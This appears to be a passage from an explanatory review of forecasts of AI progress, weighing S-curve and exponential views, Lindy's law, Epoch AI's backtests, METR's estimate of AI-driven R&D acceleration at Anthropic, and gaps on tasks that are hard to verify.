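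Forecasters who expected exponential growth were also too cautious. In mid-January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had closed about half the gap between the longest horizon at the time and 24 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

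### Alexander's reply and Lindy's law

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the S-curve paper in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that it will end at about the time someone is analysing it. The United Nations has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters expected year after year that growth in solar power would level off too.

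For trends that nobody understands well, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend is *T* years old, the chance that it continues for at least *s* more years is

*T*/(*T* + *s*).

This comes from assuming that the trend's total lifetime follows a particular Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting past any given age is inversely proportional to that age. Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, so it was seven years old. The median forecast is then another seven years, and the chance that it ends within two is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. (He also calls the seven years an average, but the average of this distribution is infinite.)

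The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 makes the trend 14 years old and lowers the chance that it ends within two years to 12.5%. As Alexander words it, though, the rule counts from the last time a trend changed shape. Time horizons and the ECI both seem to have sped up with the first reasoning models in late 2024. Measured from then, the present trend is about two years old and has about a 50% chance of changing again within two years, though that change could just as well be a further acceleration.

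The rule also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life and knows nothing else about it. For AI, we know something about spending, chips and data, so the rule works better as a starting point than as a forecast. Alexander uses it that way, and asks anyone who predicts an earlier end to name the cause. But in all his examples, forecasters expected the trend to level off too soon. ImageNet top-1 error did level off, around 2021. In 2017 its decline since AlexNet was five years old, so Lindy's law would have given a median end date of 2022. One success proves little, but it shows that the rule can also predict an end within a few years.

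### Testing for an acceleration

Forecasters can compare curves by how well they would have predicted later results, rather than by how well they fit past ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves this way on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and compared its predictions with the results of the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

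Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the first three measures most accurately. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the test shows that progress accelerated but not by how much. The test used the logarithm of the time horizon, so even the slower straight line means that the horizon grew exponentially.

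On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, a setting developers have trained for less. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change in the trend.

This is better evidence than a comparison of fits to old data, but it doesn't directly test the S-curve. None of the eight curves was logistic, and most could only stay straight or bend upwards. A slowdown could have shown up in the curve made of two joined lines, or in a flatter line for reasoning models, but it didn't. The division into reasoning and other models also partly reflects hindsight, since nobody knew in early 2024 that it would matter.

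Epoch AI's September update put the pace at 14 ECI points a year for leading reasoning models and 6 for the models before them. No model released between Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and mid-August set a new record, although the trend line had reached 164.5 by then, two points above Fable 5. This gap does not yet indicate a plateau, because the record had stood for longer between December 2024 and March 2025, and two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top two places, as Hong reports.

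The Rosetta Stone paper had found a similar change in its own data, with capability rising by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 after. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just short of the twofold threshold the paper had set for raising an alarm. In tests on simulated data, the alarm usually detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months, but on average it also went off in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that progress had accelerated, an alarm would raise that to only about 40%, even if it never missed a real acceleration.

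Part of the apparent acceleration in time horizons may come from the tasks used to measure them. The best models passed through Fithian's easy stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. Horizons would have grown unusually fast in that range even if ability improved at a constant rate. The easy stretch can't explain fast growth since GPT-5, because tasks become steadily harder again above 30 minutes.

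The speed-up is also less clear when the required success rate is higher. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or slightly below it at 80%. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, interprets the 80% record as a standstill after GPT-4, then a quick rise as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and a return to the older slope after o3. If so, the acceleration was partly catching up after the standstill.

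### The pace at Anthropic

The strongest recent claim of acceleration is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, and METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing part of the research.

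The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR relied more on other evidence, but outsiders can't check most of what it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

That part can be read in at least two ways. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well.

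A one-time jump and a faster pace are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year. If it jumps by 7 points and then returns to its old pace, it will have gained 14.5 points after six months. If its pace doubles instead, it will have gained 15. After 18 months the gains would be 29.5 and 45 points, so another year of models would make the two cases much easier to distinguish.

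There is a similar disagreement about why OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. That would make the loss fall faster for a while even without help from AI systems doing research, and the decline would slow again once OpenAI had used up the backlog.

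Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers' work by much more. Computing power also contributes to progress, and AI has not made it grow faster, so better methods would have to arrive about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

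The agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation is sensitive to the weight given to labour. If methods must improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must speed up 6-fold with equal weights, 4-fold if labour gets two thirds of the weight, and nearly 16-fold if it gets one third. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

### Tasks that need judgement

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, mathematics and similar work, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check.

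*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, includes tasks of that harder kind. Models did much worse on them, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Results from two kinds of task at a single date can't show a trend, and models might be improving quickly from a low level.

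*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the charts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons calculated from the ECI were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of growth at the latest pace.

A constant gap of this size would not affect the doubling time. METR reports similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is too short to establish this. If the gap kept widening, time horizons on checkable tasks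 would be a poor guide even to the rate of progress in ordinary research work.
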